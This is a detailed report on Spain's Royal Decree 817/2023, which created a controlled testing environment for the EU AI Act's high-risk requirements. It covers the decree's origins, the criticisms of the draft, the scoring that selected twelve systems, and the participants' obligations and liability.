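# Spain's Royal Decree 817/2023 and its controlled testing environment for the EU AI Act

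## Why Spain set up a testing environment before the AI Act was law

Royal Decree 817/2023 of 8 November 2023, a Spanish government regulation, created a controlled testing environment, or sandbox, for artificial intelligence. Companies and public bodies could use it to try out the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems before those requirements became binding. The requirements come from the AI Act, now Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In November 2023 the Act was still a proposal, and the EU's institutions had not yet agreed on its wording.

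The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, imposes strict requirements on a high-risk group and requires little of most others beyond some transparency. For Spain's trial, Article 3 of *Real Decreto 817/2023* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2023) set out three ways a system could count as high-risk. It could be a product that, like many medical devices, already needed an outside assessment under EU law before sale. It could perform a safety function in such a product. Or it could serve a listed purpose in one of eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that filters job applications and software that scores people's creditworthiness. A listed system counted only if its output mattered to the decision and could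 therefore put health, safety, workers' rights or fundamental rights at significant risk.

The Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), an office inside the digital ministry, was in charge of the testing environment. Its general task is to promote ethical use of AI in Spain that respects citizens' rights (BOE, 2025). The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) later helped to assess applications. The government approved the agency's statute in August 2023, and according to Pinsent Masons' *Spain legislates for first EU AI Act regulatory sandbox*, it was expected to start work that December, so it was not yet running when the decree came out.

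### A sandbox that suspended no rules

Regulators borrowed the word "sandbox" from computing. Ponce Solé (2026) defines sandboxes as controlled spaces, physical (such as city streets) or digital, in which public authorities let people observe and evaluate new products and services under real conditions. Ponce Solé notes that some sandboxes do not suspend any rules, and the Spanish one suspended none, although many readers will associate the word with a temporary exemption.

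Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, had already examined sandboxes for finance, electricity, industry, start-ups and transport when it received the draft decree in July 2023. Its *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023) called the AI sandbox *sui generis*. A sandbox normally helps a government write or revise its rules, or temporarily exempts participants from some of them. In this one, participants volunteered for obligations that did not yet exist, which the EU would set in a regulation that applies directly in every member state. This gave practice to both the participants and the authorities that would later have to supervise them.

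The decree gave participants no immunity from existing rules or the coming AI Act, and they had to obey all the EU and national law that applied to them. The law firm ECIJA nevertheless told its clients in its *Nota informativa* (2023) that companies could test innovations without the risk of breaking those rules or the Act.

### From Brussels to a caretaker cabinet

Spain and the European Commission launched the pilot at an event in Brussels on 27 June 2022. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2022) reported that Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, and Nadia Calviño, Spain's first vice-president, opened the event online. The European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022) gave a timetable of tests from October 2022 and results in the second half of 2023, while Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU. Other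 member states could follow the pilot or join it.

None of these dates were met. Spain did not have the law on which it would base the decree until December 2022, and the ministry put a draft out for public comment only in May 2023. Amendments to the AI Act in June 2023 then gave Spain another reason to go ahead. As the law firm Garrigues explained, they would oblige every member state to set up at least one sandbox, which the original proposal had only recommended.

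In October 2023, before the decree was approved, SEDIA opened pre-registration. Organisations could register interest in taking part as providers (those that develop AI systems and market them under their own name) or as users, and professionals could offer to join an expert advisory council. According to the trade news site ESMARTCITY, registering gave no preference in the later call. Carme Artigas, who headed SEDIA, said in Sifted's *Spain fires the starting gun for its AI sandbox* (2023) that 52 organisations had expressed interest and 137 experts had volunteered by the end of the month.

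Some of the start-ups in that article were uneasy about the work. The head of Shakers, a recruitment company that had applied, wanted money to hire one more person for the paperwork. A co-founder of TalentFY, whose software scores job candidates, said his company had eight people and no lawyer. Artigas refused subsidies, which she called "discriminatory", and argued that participants would gain a competitive advantage by preparing before everyone else. She added that anyone who could not spare people and time should stay out.

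The cabinet approved the decree on 7 November 2023, and it took effect on 10 November, the day after publication. Spain had been under a caretaker government since the general election in July. Article 21 of Law 50/1997 limits such a government to ordinary business, except in properly documented cases of urgency or for reasons of general interest that it expressly justifies. In the preamble, the drafters cited and paraphrased Article 21 but did not state which exception applied or whether they regarded the decree as ordinary business. Elsewhere in the preamble, the government cited the need for speed as its reason for skipping the usual delay before entry into force, and a general interest in experimenting with the new rules. Both points could have been used to argue for an exception, but the government did not connect either to its caretaker status.

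### Legal basis, purpose and money

The government relied on Article 16 of Law 28/2022, the start-up law, which permits controlled testing environments for limited periods. Their purpose must be to assess the usefulness, viability and impact of technological innovations in regulated activities, of new goods and services, or of alternative ways for authorities to supervise them. Under the law, overriding reasons of general interest justify such environments. The decree fits these purposes a little loosely, since SEDIA wanted to learn how organisations could comply with a regulation more than whether their inventions worked. The purpose concerning supervision is probably the closest match.

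The government wanted the exercise to produce guidance, above all for small and medium-sized companies. SEDIA would give participants preliminary guides, correct them based on the participants' experience of applying them, and publish the final versions. It would also publish a report with conclusions and good practices. The European Commission could use the material for EU guidelines, and standards bodies could use it for technical standards. The government also left open the possibility of a software tool that any organisation could use to run a first, non-binding check on itself.

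The decree's first additional provision required SEDIA to do all this "exclusively" with the means it already had. Neither participants nor expert advisers received any payment. Yet the European Commission had announced a budget of about €4.3 million over roughly three years from Spain's share of the EU recovery funds, and Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) gave the same figure for the investment when the project closed. The most likely explanation is that the recovery money already counted among SEDIA's means, though the decree does not address this.

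### Testing against an unfinished text

In November 2023, the AI Act had several versions but no final text against which to test compliance. The Commission had published its proposal in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had settled its position in late 2022, and the European Parliament had adopted a different one in June 2023. The three institutions were still negotiating when Spain's cabinet approved the decree, as ESMARTCITY (2023) reported.

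Spain based the decree on the Council's version of the AI Act. Annex I takes its seven requirements for high-risk systems from that text: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, transparency towards users, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and cybersecurity. Annex II reproduces the Council's list of high-risk uses. If the negotiators changed something important, SEDIA was to update the technical documents it had given to participants. The decree would still follow the Council's version, which was workable as long as the final law kept the same basic structure.

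General-purpose systems and foundation models fitted the sandbox less well than high-risk systems did. The decree defines general-purpose systems as those that perform broadly applicable functions, such as generating text or translating, and foundation models as those that learn from large quantities of unlabelled data and can then adapt to many tasks. Linklaters' *Spain* gave ChatGPT as an example of what the sandbox would admit. The government included general-purpose systems because others could build them into high-risk ones. But Article 11 of the decree contains only the high-risk requirements, so a company with a language model would have had to test it against rules for uses the model might never have. The problem stayed theoretical, because the December 2024 call admitted only high-risk systems.

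### What the critics asked for

The CNMC broadly welcomed the draft but worried that the sandbox could give participants an unfair advantage. It reasoned that, because taking part was voluntary and cost money, applicants must expect some benefit. It wanted enough places for nearly everyone interested, prompt publication of everything learned, and guides written only by public authorities. The final text did not fully meet any of these wishes. Places remained limited, SEDIA could decide when to publish the guides, and Article 18 lets third parties help prepare them. In the preamble, the government denied that the sandbox created any competitive advantage, on the grounds that its results would be public. A week earlier, Artigas had recommended it to start-ups because it would give them a competitive advantage, and the CNMC's reasoning supports her view.

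The authority was also concerned that the decree would end abruptly. By its summary of the draft, the decree would last 36 months or until the AI Act entered into force, and it asked for a way to carry projects over into the new regime. The final text has no such provision, but it let the decree run until the AI Act became applicable in Spain, rather than until it entered into force. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than four months before SEDIA opened its call, so under the earlier wording the decree would have lapsed before anyone could apply.

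The consumer federation CECU first complained that it had little time to comment on the May draft. Its most serious objection was that Spain might host trials of systems that the EU would ban a few months later (CECU, 2023). The European Parliament's committees had just voted to prohibit several uses that the draft treated only as high-risk, including software that police use to estimate how likely a person is to offend.

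| Request | Asked by | Outcome in the final decree |
|---|---|---|
| Define "foundation model" | CNMC | Yes, in Article 3 |
| Clarify what a safety component is | CNMC | Yes: a part with a safety function whose failure endangers people or property |
| Reconsider equal access for all three categories of AI | CNMC | No |
| Reconsider the rule that participants need a base in Spain | CNMC | No; the preamble defends it |
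| Admit individuals as users, and more than one system per provider | CNMC | No |
| Stop excluding systems that serve only scientific research | CNMC | Yes |
| Make the selection criteria more concrete | CNMC | Left to each call, which had to set the weights |
| Drop preferences for public bodies and, in later calls, for companies of a certain size | CNMC | Mostly; start-ups and smaller companies still earned credit |
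| Limit exchanges of sensitive information at joint meetings | CNMC | No specific limit; general confidentiality rules applied |
| Use the Parliament's improvements as well as the Council's text | CECU | No |
| Define AI more clearly and broadly | CECU | Reworded, but "a certain level of autonomy" is still vague |
| Treat every listed use as high-risk, without a further test | CECU | No; the test stayed, with workers' rights added |
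| Add insurance to the high-risk list | CECU | Yes, for life and health insurance |
| Remove exceptions for small companies from that list | CECU | No |
| Keep out police risk prediction, police emotion detection and remote biometric identification | CECU | No; only some real-time biometric uses stayed out |
| Require a fundamental-rights impact assessment | CECU | No, though participants owed a gender impact report |
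| Give affected people rights to an explanation and to challenge decisions | CECU | No |
| Make it easier for injured people to claim damages | CECU | No; liability still required a breach or fault |
| Specify what follows a serious incident | CECU | Partly: SEDIA could end the participant's tests |
| Fix a time for publishing the guides | CECU | No |
| Settle what happens to systems once the trial ends | CECU | No |
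| Open applications to public comment | CECU | No |
| Give civil society a seat on the monitoring committee | CECU | No; the committee itself disappeared |
| Let the expert advisers contribute to the guides | CECU | Yes |

A "yes" in the table does not prove that the request caused the change. For instance, the government copied the Council's list, which includes insurance, into Annex II, so insurance may have been included even without CECU's request. CECU had also praised the May draft for requiring a report from the competent national authority when SEDIA assessed applications, but the final Article 8 has no such step.

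The influence of the data protection authority, the AEPD, is harder to trace. The preamble lists an AEPD report among those that the ministry obtained, but does not describe what the agency requested. The July draft that the CNMC reviewed had five annexes, and the final decree has seven. One of the new annexes is a form in which applicants declared that they complied with data protection law. The other lists documents that SEDIA could demand as proof, with links to the AEPD's own checklists. The AEPD probably influenced these additions, but the decree does not identify who proposed them.

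## Who could apply and how twelve systems were chosen

SEDIA could have invited applications as soon as the decree took effect in November 2023, but it didn't publish its first call until thirteen months later, on 20 December 2024. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024) said the call fulfilled a commitment the minister had made that October, but did not explain the wait.

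The AI Act is the most likely reason for the wait. In October 2023, esmartcity.es (2023) reported that the Act would be approved before the end of the year, but it did not enter into force until August 2024. An early call would have had participants working from a text that was still changing. Changes at SEDIA may also have contributed. The government was moving it from the economy ministry to a new digital ministry, and in September 2024 appointed a new secretary of state, María González Veracruz. The wait used up more than a third of the 36 months that the decree could last.

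### What the call changed

The decree first used the Council's draft of the AI Act as its reference. By December 2024 the Act was law, and SEDIA's call used the final text's requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2.

SEDIA also limited entry to high-risk systems, excluding the general-purpose systems and foundation models that the decree had included. For AI in regulated products, it accepted only systems covered by EU law on machinery, medical devices or in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples taken from the body, such as blood). It capped places at twelve, although 52 organisations had expressed interest in 2023.

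### Eligibility

The main applicant had to be a provider and hold the intellectual property rights to its system. Companies, public administrations and other public bodies qualified if they were resident in Spain or had a permanent establishment there. A private organisation elsewhere in the EU could also apply if it had some link with a company resident in Spain, according to SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), the slides for an information day on 9 January.

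Each application had to include between one and five small or medium-sized companies or start-ups. A small provider presumably met this condition by itself, while a large one such as Airbus needed a smaller partner. Organisations that used the system or had helped to develop it could also join, but only if SEDIA admitted the provider. The decree had required users to file their own applications, but under the call the provider could include them in its own.

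The system could already be on the market or in use. Otherwise, it had to be nearly ready, which SEDIA measured by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in normal operation). At level 6, developers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. The required level was at least 6 according to SEDIA's slides, but "greater than 6" according to the ministry's web page on the call.

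Article 5.6 of the decree, as BOE published it, kept out five kinds of system:

- systems for military, defence or national security activities
- systems that use subliminal techniques to change people's behaviour in ways likely to harm them or others
- systems that do the same by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation
- systems that score people on their social behaviour or personality, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
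- systems that identify people remotely and in real time, in places open to the public, for law enforcement

The government exempted police systems from the ban on real-time identification if they were strictly necessary to search for specific victims or missing children, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The ban did not cover other uses of facial recognition in public. One of the twelve systems that SEDIA admitted, BioSurveillance by Herta Security, recognises many faces at once in crowded places.

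### From application to resolution

Every applicant had to submit a signed technical report and a declaration about intellectual property. Some also needed a declaration on data protection, a favourable report from the authority for their sector, or signed commitments from their partners.

Official documents give two closing dates because the ministry extended the original deadline of 23 January 2025 to 30 January. A fault in the ministry's online office had prevented applicants from filing from 14 to 17 January. In the ministry's *Resolución sobre ampliación del plazo para la presentación de solicitudes* (2025), signed on 20 January, González Veracruz blamed the fault on the transfer of units from the economy ministry and granted the extension.

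SEDIA received 44 applications, and half of them had faulty or missing documents. On 7 February it gave those 22 applicants ten working days to correct the problems. In the ministry's correction list (2025), 18 of the 22 had problems with the technical report. Nine of the twelve systems SEDIA later admitted were on that list, so mistakes at this stage had little effect on selection.

On 6 March SEDIA sent 41 applications on for scoring and excluded the other three, which are listed in an annex to the ministry's *Resolución de la Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) of that date. Two were duplicates. Quanta of Meaning had applied twice with a system called TruthTalker, and Tinámica had applied twice with its CV-screening software. SEDIA dropped one copy of each and scored the other. The third, from the National Institute of Public Administration, was excluded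 because the institute did not count as the provider of the system it had entered, AGEdigit@l.

SEDIA published the ministry's *Propuesta de resolución de la convocatoria* (2025) on 3 April, and the minister, Óscar López, announced the twelve provisional winners the same day. Applicants had ten working days to object. Only two did, Ubikare Zainketak and Findspo, and SEDIA rejected both objections. González Veracruz signed the final resolution on 24 April. Applicants could ask her to reconsider it within one month or challenge it in the administrative courts within two.

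This was later than both of SEDIA's time limits. The decree set a maximum of 60 working days from the publication of the call. SEDIA's call allowed 66, although a call ranks below a royal decree and could not normally extend that maximum. Counted from 20 December, the shorter limit ended around 19 March and the longer one around 27 March. Even the proposal came after both dates, and the signature came on roughly the 84th working day. The extra week for applications explains only part of the delay.

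The delay mattered because, under the decree, applicants could treat silence after the deadline as a refusal. For about a month, all 41 could have appealed on that basis, including the twelve that SEDIA was about to admit.

### How SEDIA scored the applications

The decree listed the selection criteria and left their weights to each call. SEDIA divided 100 points as follows.

| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum to pass |
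|---|---|---|
| Innovation or technological complexity | 20 | 10 |
| Social, business or public-interest impact | 30 | 15 |
| Explainability and transparency of the algorithm | 5 | None |
| Alignment with Spain's Charter of Digital Rights | 5 | None |
| Maturity of the system | 5 | None |
| Quality of the technical report | 10 | None |
| Type of organisations taking part | 25 | None |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

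The mix of organisations was worth a quarter of the total points, and an application could gain points for including small companies, start-ups, users and development partners. Explainability and digital rights together were worth only ten points, which is low for a scheme about trustworthy AI but fits the trial's purpose. SEDIA wanted to learn how organisations bring their systems up to the Act's standard, and it would have learned less from systems that already met it.

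SEDIA chose the two highest-scoring applications in each sector, provided they had passed the thresholds, rather than the twelve highest scores overall. In January it had told applicants that it would give priority to a variety of systems and listed nine groups, but the call did not fix a number per group. The limit of two appears in the ministry's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), the final decision of 24 April. This rule could have produced eighteen winners for twelve places, but it produced eleven because only one machinery application survived and three groups had none.

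### The twelve systems

The scores below come from the April resolution. The descriptions follow the ministry's press release of 3 April, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025).

| Provider | What the system does | Sector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imotion Analytics | Monitors transport infrastructure for incidents and unusual events | Critical infrastructure | 81.50 |
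| Veridas | Checks buyers' age at vending machines that sell products such as tobacco | Biometrics | 78.85 |
| Adevinta Jobs | Compares candidates' CVs with job offers on the InfoJobs site and ranks them | Employment | 77.08 |
| Dedomena | Assesses people's creditworthiness from their bank transactions | Essential services | 77.00 |
| Herta Security | Recognises faces in video of crowds | Biometrics | 72.13 |
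| Loradix Red | Protects data flows in the remote management of electricity distribution | Critical infrastructure | 71.08 |
| Tucuvi Care | Monitors patients through phone calls by a virtual assistant | Medical devices | 69.60 |
| Bit&Brain | Helps to treat and prevent sleep problems with data from wearable devices | Medical devices | 68.20 |
| FCITICG, a Galician research foundation | Processes transcripts of communications at Galicia's 112 emergency centre | Essential services | 65.45 |
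| Airbus Operations | Answers workers' questions about operating instructions | Machinery | 63.33 |
| Made of Genes | Estimates a person's risk of diseases such as diabetes from clinical, laboratory and genetic data | In vitro diagnostics | 60.45 |
| Shakers | Matches freelancers with business projects | Employment | 53.98 |

Eleven of the twelve providers were companies. The ministry expected up to 18 small and medium-sized companies and six start-ups at the first meeting, with one French organisation among the participants.

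Airbus built its assistant on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. General-purpose models could therefore still enter the trial as components of other systems, although the call no longer admitted them on their own.

### What the sector rule changed

The sector rule hurt the Galician health service most. Its application, for a generative AI tool that searches and analyses medical records, scored 67.465, higher than four of the systems that SEDIA admitted. But SEDIA rejected it because it came third among medical devices, 0.735 points behind Bit&Brain.

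Shakers, the recruitment company that had worried about the paperwork in 2023, gained most from the sector rule. It had to correct three of its documents in February 2025. Its 53.98 points were enough because only two other employment applications remained, from Adevinta, which scored far more, and Tinámica, which scored slightly less, with 50.925. Six applicants scored higher than Shakers and lost only because of the sector rule.

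After choosing two systems per sector, SEDIA had one place left. It chose Made of Genes over the Galician health service, which had scored seven points more. Made of Genes had also entered its system as a medical device, but the system falls under the EU regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which is separate from the one on other medical devices. SEDIA justified the choice by citing the decree's general aim of a varied selection. The argument is reasonable, since the company must combine a different set of product rules with the AI Act.

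Herta Security's second system, BioObserver, scored 60.99. SEDIA refused it because each provider could take part with only one system. Without that limit, BioObserver would still have missed out, because Veridas and Herta's own BioSurveillance had already taken the two places in biometrics.

The sector rule changed very little. A simple ranking by score of the systems that passed the thresholds, limited to one per provider, would have produced the same list, except with the Galician health service in place of Shakers. Made of Genes would have come twelfth and entered on points alone. This was partly luck, since SEDIA could not have predicted that the best scores would be so well spread across sectors.

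### Why SEDIA refused 29 applications

SEDIA gave each refused applicant one or more standard reasons, which the table below sorts into three groups. "Lost to others" covers eight applications that were not among the best two in their sector, plus BioObserver.

| Sector | Scored or screened | Not shown to be high-risk | Below a threshold | Lost to others | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics | 14 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
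| Critical infrastructure | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Essential services | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Employment | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Biometrics | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Machinery | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Education | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Migration and asylum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Law, justice and democratic processes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 12 |

Only EDT Partners, an applicant in education, lost a place because of the thresholds, as it had no competitors left in its sector. BIAlert Sepsis, a medical system, scored 49.775, less than a quarter of a point below the overall minimum. AItheroscope, also medical, scored 59.715 in total and fell short only on innovation. Neither medical system would have been admitted anyway, because other medical applications had scored higher.

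The nine applicants that failed to show their system was high-risk received no score. Some may have offered general-purpose tools, judging by names such as CapibaraGPT and GPTADVISOR. Such systems could have qualified under the decree, but not under the call.

It is unclear what standard SEDIA applied to these nine. Its stock reason cited the definition in Article 3 of the decree, which relies on the Council's old list of high-risk uses, but the call had its own list, which corresponded to the final AI Act. For instance, SEDIA's January slides listed the monitoring of prohibited behaviour in exams as a high-risk use, while the decree's list for education covers only admissions and the assessment of learning. Smiley Owl Tech, which sells software for supervising online exams, was one of the nine. The older list would explain its refusal, but SEDIA cannot have applied that list strictly to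 everyone, because the only biometric use on it is remote identification and Veridas was admitted with an age check at vending machines.

Two other admissions raise similar doubts. Airbus's assistant answers questions about a document, and it is not obvious why that makes it a safety component of a machine. Loradix applied with a cybersecurity system, but recital 55 of the AI Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The technical reports may contain good answers, but they are confidential, and SEDIA published only a score for each system it admitted. A company can therefore learn little from these decisions about whether its own product is high-risk.

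No systems from education, migration or justice were chosen because few organisations applied; these sectors produced only five of the 41 applications. In education, EDT Partners scored 39.725 and missed three thresholds, and Smiley Owl Tech received no score. In migration, Ecode's asylum system had the lowest score of all, 30.75, and was not mature enough. Findspo's DEMETRA was also too immature, and SEDIA did not accept that it was high-risk. TruthTalker, the only justice application, failed for the same reason. No police force, court or immigration authority applied as a provider.

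## What participants had to do and what protection they had

Each of the twelve providers first agreed on an adaptation plan with SEDIA (the decree calls it an implementation plan). The plan set out which requirements the provider would work on, in what order and with what resources. SEDIA would later judge the system against this plan and could remove a participant that did not supply the people and time it had promised.

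### The eight requirements

Article 11 of the decree, as published in the BOE, lists eight requirements. They cover the same subjects as the seven in the Council's draft, but the decree lists instructions for use separately from transparency. The last column of the table gives an invented example for each requirement, based on Dedomena's credit-scoring tool. These examples do not describe what Dedomena did.

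| Requirement | What the provider had to do | Illustration: a credit-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Set up, document and maintain a system for managing the risks of the AI system | Work out which people the tool might wrongly rate as bad borrowers, and reduce that risk |
| Data quality | Train, validate and test the system on data that meet SEDIA's quality criteria | Check that the data include enough self-employed people, whose income is irregular |
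| Technical documentation | Describe the system and its development, and keep the description up to date | Record where the bank data came from and how staff cleaned them |
| Automatic records | Make the system log events throughout its life, and keep the logs | Store each score with the version of the model that produced it |
| Transparency | Design the system so that users can interpret its results and avoid discriminatory bias | Show the bank which spending patterns lowered a score |
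| Instructions for use | Supply clear, complete and current instructions in electronic form | Warn the bank that scores are unreliable for people with new accounts |
| Human oversight | Let people supervise the system while it is in use, through a suitable interface | Let a loan officer question and overrule a score |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an adequate level of all three and hold it over the system's life | Test whether predictions still hold in a recession, and protect the data from tampering |

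"User" here means the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The requirements on transparency and instructions would therefore help the bank understand a credit score, but they did not give the loan applicant an explanation.

Article 11 sets no numerical standards. It requires an "adequate" level of accuracy, for example, without defining "adequate", so a great deal depended on the specifications that SEDIA supplied. Participants could also use existing technical standards, and earlier assessments based on them, as evidence that they had met a requirement.

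SEDIA planned monthly meetings where participants would compare their progress, sometimes with other ministries or the European Commission present. Participants also had to tell SEDIA how well its guides worked and how it could improve them. All of this had to be in Spanish.

After implementing the requirements, each provider had to write a gender impact report on how the changes had affected the gender gap. A credit-scoring company could compare its tool's errors for women and men before and after the changes. It is less clear what Loradix could have reported, since its system protects data flows in an electricity network. The decree's annexes contain no method or template for this report.

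### Self-assessment and SEDIA's review

The provider then assessed its own system, together with the user if one was taking part. They had to check four things:

- that the system met the requirements in the adaptation plan
- that the provider's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for keeping the AI system compliant, followed SEDIA's specifications
- that the system's development and the plan for monitoring it matched the technical documentation
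- that the documentation was complete

The quality management system was an addition to the eight requirements. It may have been one of the heavier demands for a company of eight people, because it concerns how the whole organisation works and not only the software.

SEDIA reviewed the documents. If it was satisfied, it invited the provider to present the self-assessment and justify its conclusions. A successful presentation completed the declaration of compliance and closed the first stage. If SEDIA was not satisfied, the provider had three months to correct the failures, and SEDIA could demand specific tests. A provider that still fell short had to leave the trial.

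SEDIA mainly reviewed paperwork. It could order tests but did not have to, and the decree did not require anyone independent to examine the software. SEDIA had also written the guides and advised the participants whose work it was judging. The legal scholar Ponce Solé (2026) warns in *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España* that continuous contact with companies can make a regulator more lenient. The decree allowed SEDIA to invite other authorities as observers, who could raise an alert if they thought a participant might be breaking the law. A body responsible for certifying a regulated product could also observe the self-assessment.

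The declaration had no legal effect outside the trial. A medical device that was not yet on sale still had to pass its ordinary conformity assessment first. Under Article 3 of the decree, the self-assessment could "serve as a reference" for the future assessment under the AI Act. A company could therefore reuse its work, but no certifying body had to accept it.

### Monitoring the system in use

In the second stage, the provider carried out its post-market monitoring plan. It had to collect data from users or other sources and keep checking that the system met the requirements. The monitoring had to be proportionate to the system's risks and purpose. If the system had been on the market before the trial, the provider could limit the monitoring to one or more of its users.

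A credit-scoring company, for instance, could compare its predictions with actual defaults. But borrowers often default years after taking out a loan, so a short trial could test the monitoring better than it could test the accuracy of the scores.

Participating users had to follow SEDIA's monitoring guides too. SEDIA could expel a user that did not, after a warning.

### Duties throughout the trial

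Participants had to report any serious incident that might break existing law as soon as they knew of it, and show what they had done to reduce the risk. If a system fell under sector-specific rules, SEDIA passed the report to that sector's authority, which decided what to do.

The reporting duty is poorly worded. Article 3 defines an "incident" as a failure to follow certain procedures "without harmful consequences". Read literally, this excludes any event that injured someone, and even a serious incident would have to be harmless. The drafters can hardly have meant this. Even on a generous reading, though, participants did not have to report harm that involved no possible breach of the law.

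Participants also had to give SEDIA any information it requested about their systems and their work in the trial. They had to notify SEDIA before any substantial change to the company's ownership or to any aspect of the system that the trial had evaluated. SEDIA then decided whether they could continue and on what terms. This could cause difficulties for participants whose software depended on another company's model. If Google replaced the version of Gemini behind Airbus's assistant, for example, Airbus might have needed SEDIA's permission to stay in the trial.

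Data protection law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applied in full. Participants had to keep personal data in their own systems. SEDIA could ask for evidence such as a record of data processing, an analysis of the risks to people's rights, a procedure for data breaches, and an impact assessment or an explanation of why none was necessary. Participants also had to follow intellectual property law and any rules for their sector, and users had to follow employment law with their own staff.

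A company relying on the decree alone would have found several wrong cross-references. The data protection form cites Article 13 as the basis for ending a participant's tests, but Article 13 covers the declaration of compliance, and termination is in Article 25. Article 21 cites Article 15 for confidentiality, but the confidentiality rules are in Article 18. These errors are probably left over from an earlier numbering.

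### Liability for damage

Article 17 made providers and participating users liable for damage that anyone suffered through the use of the system in the trial, if the damage came from a breach of the rules or from fault, negligence or intent. Someone refused a bank loan because of a faulty score would have had to show one of these causes as well as the loss and the error.

The decree did not require participants to take out insurance or deposit a guarantee. It also did not address cases where a participant caused damage by following bad advice from SEDIA. Other laws could still have helped the injured person. A royal decree ranks below an act of parliament, so Article 17 presumably left any stricter liability under consumer law intact.

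### Leaving the trial

A participant could ask to withdraw for justified reasons. SEDIA had fifteen working days to decide, and if it did not answer, the request counted as granted, whereas an unanswered application to join had counted as refused. SEDIA owed no compensation to anyone who left, and the duty of confidentiality continued after withdrawal.

SEDIA could also end a participant's tests early if:

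- the participant broke the decree, the call or the terms of its admission
- it no longer met the conditions for eligibility
- it withheld information
- its system had a serious incident or malfunction
- someone identified a risk that the technical report had not foreseen
- it did not provide the resources in its adaptation plan
- it failed the declaration of compliance or did not implement the requirements in time

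The call could add further grounds. If a provider had to leave, its user had to leave too, and SEDIA could offer the place to the next applicant.

The ground concerning unforeseen risks is the most questionable, because one reason to test a system is to find such risks, and a company might hesitate to report one if doing so could end its participation. SEDIA did not have to use this power, and a sensible official would normally ask for a correction first, but the decree assured participants of that only where the problem was a failed declaration.

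The decree's main procedural protection was that, before terminating a participant's tests, SEDIA had to hear the participant and then give a reasoned decision within fifteen working days.

### What participants received

Participants received free guidance. SEDIA could give them technical guides and individual advice, and it could appoint independent experts to help with the requirements and the self-assessment. The experts could not take part in the trial as providers or users.

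SEDIA had to keep participants' commercial plans, trade secrets and internal procedures confidential, along with what they disclosed in the self-assessment. However, SEDIA or a third party could use the information in guides if it was fully anonymous and its use respected the companies' commercial interests. SEDIA needed a participant's consent to present that participant's practice as an example. It could also share reports on the results with other relevant authorities.

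Anonymity is difficult with twelve participants whose names and products are public. Only Airbus had a machinery system, so readers could easily guess the source of any lesson about machinery. A company could worry more about its report being shared with other authorities, because Article 18 does not prohibit them from using it to open an investigation.

Participants that completed every stage and delivered a final report to SEDIA received a certificate of participation and a report evaluating their results. Ponce Solé suggests that proof of passing a sandbox's tests can help a company raise money. The Spanish certificate may have helped somewhat in this way, although it certified that a company had taken part, not that its product was lawful.

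### How this compares with the AI Act's sandboxes

Articles 57 and 59 of the AI Act offer participants in the Act's own sandboxes more protection, but neither article applied yet when the Spanish trial closed in June 2026. The EU published a regulation amending the Act on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 57 now also allows the EU's AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for some systems (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The Spanish scheme is most fairly compared with the Act's 2024 text, which was the law throughout the trial.

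Under that text, authorities may not fine participants for breaching the AI Act if the participants keep to their sandbox plan and the terms of participation, and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. *Chapter VI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines the sandbox plan as a document that the provider and the authority agree, setting out the objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and requirements. The plan closely resembles Spain's adaptation plan. The protection from fines also covers other laws, such as the GDPR, if the authority responsible for them took an active part in supervision and gave guidance on how to comply. Participants remain liable for damage to third parties.

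The Spanish decree did not protect participants from fines, even if they followed SEDIA's advice. This made little difference for the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because they did not yet apply and nobody could be fined for breaking them. It could have mattered a good deal for data protection, because Dedomena used bank transactions, Herta Security used faces and Made of Genes used genetic data. If one of them had followed SEDIA's advice and still broken the GDPR, the data protection authority could still have fined it.

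Article 57 also requires the authority to give the participant an exit report on its activities, results and lessons, which the provider can use in its conformity assessment. Certifying bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. The report can be made public if both sides explicitly agree, according to the 2024 text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. Spain's evaluation report contained similar material, but no one had to take it into account.

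Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that even an exit report does not create a presumption that the system complies. A provider can obtain that presumption by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has recognised for this purpose. Ahern sees this as one reason companies may prefer other routes over a sandbox.

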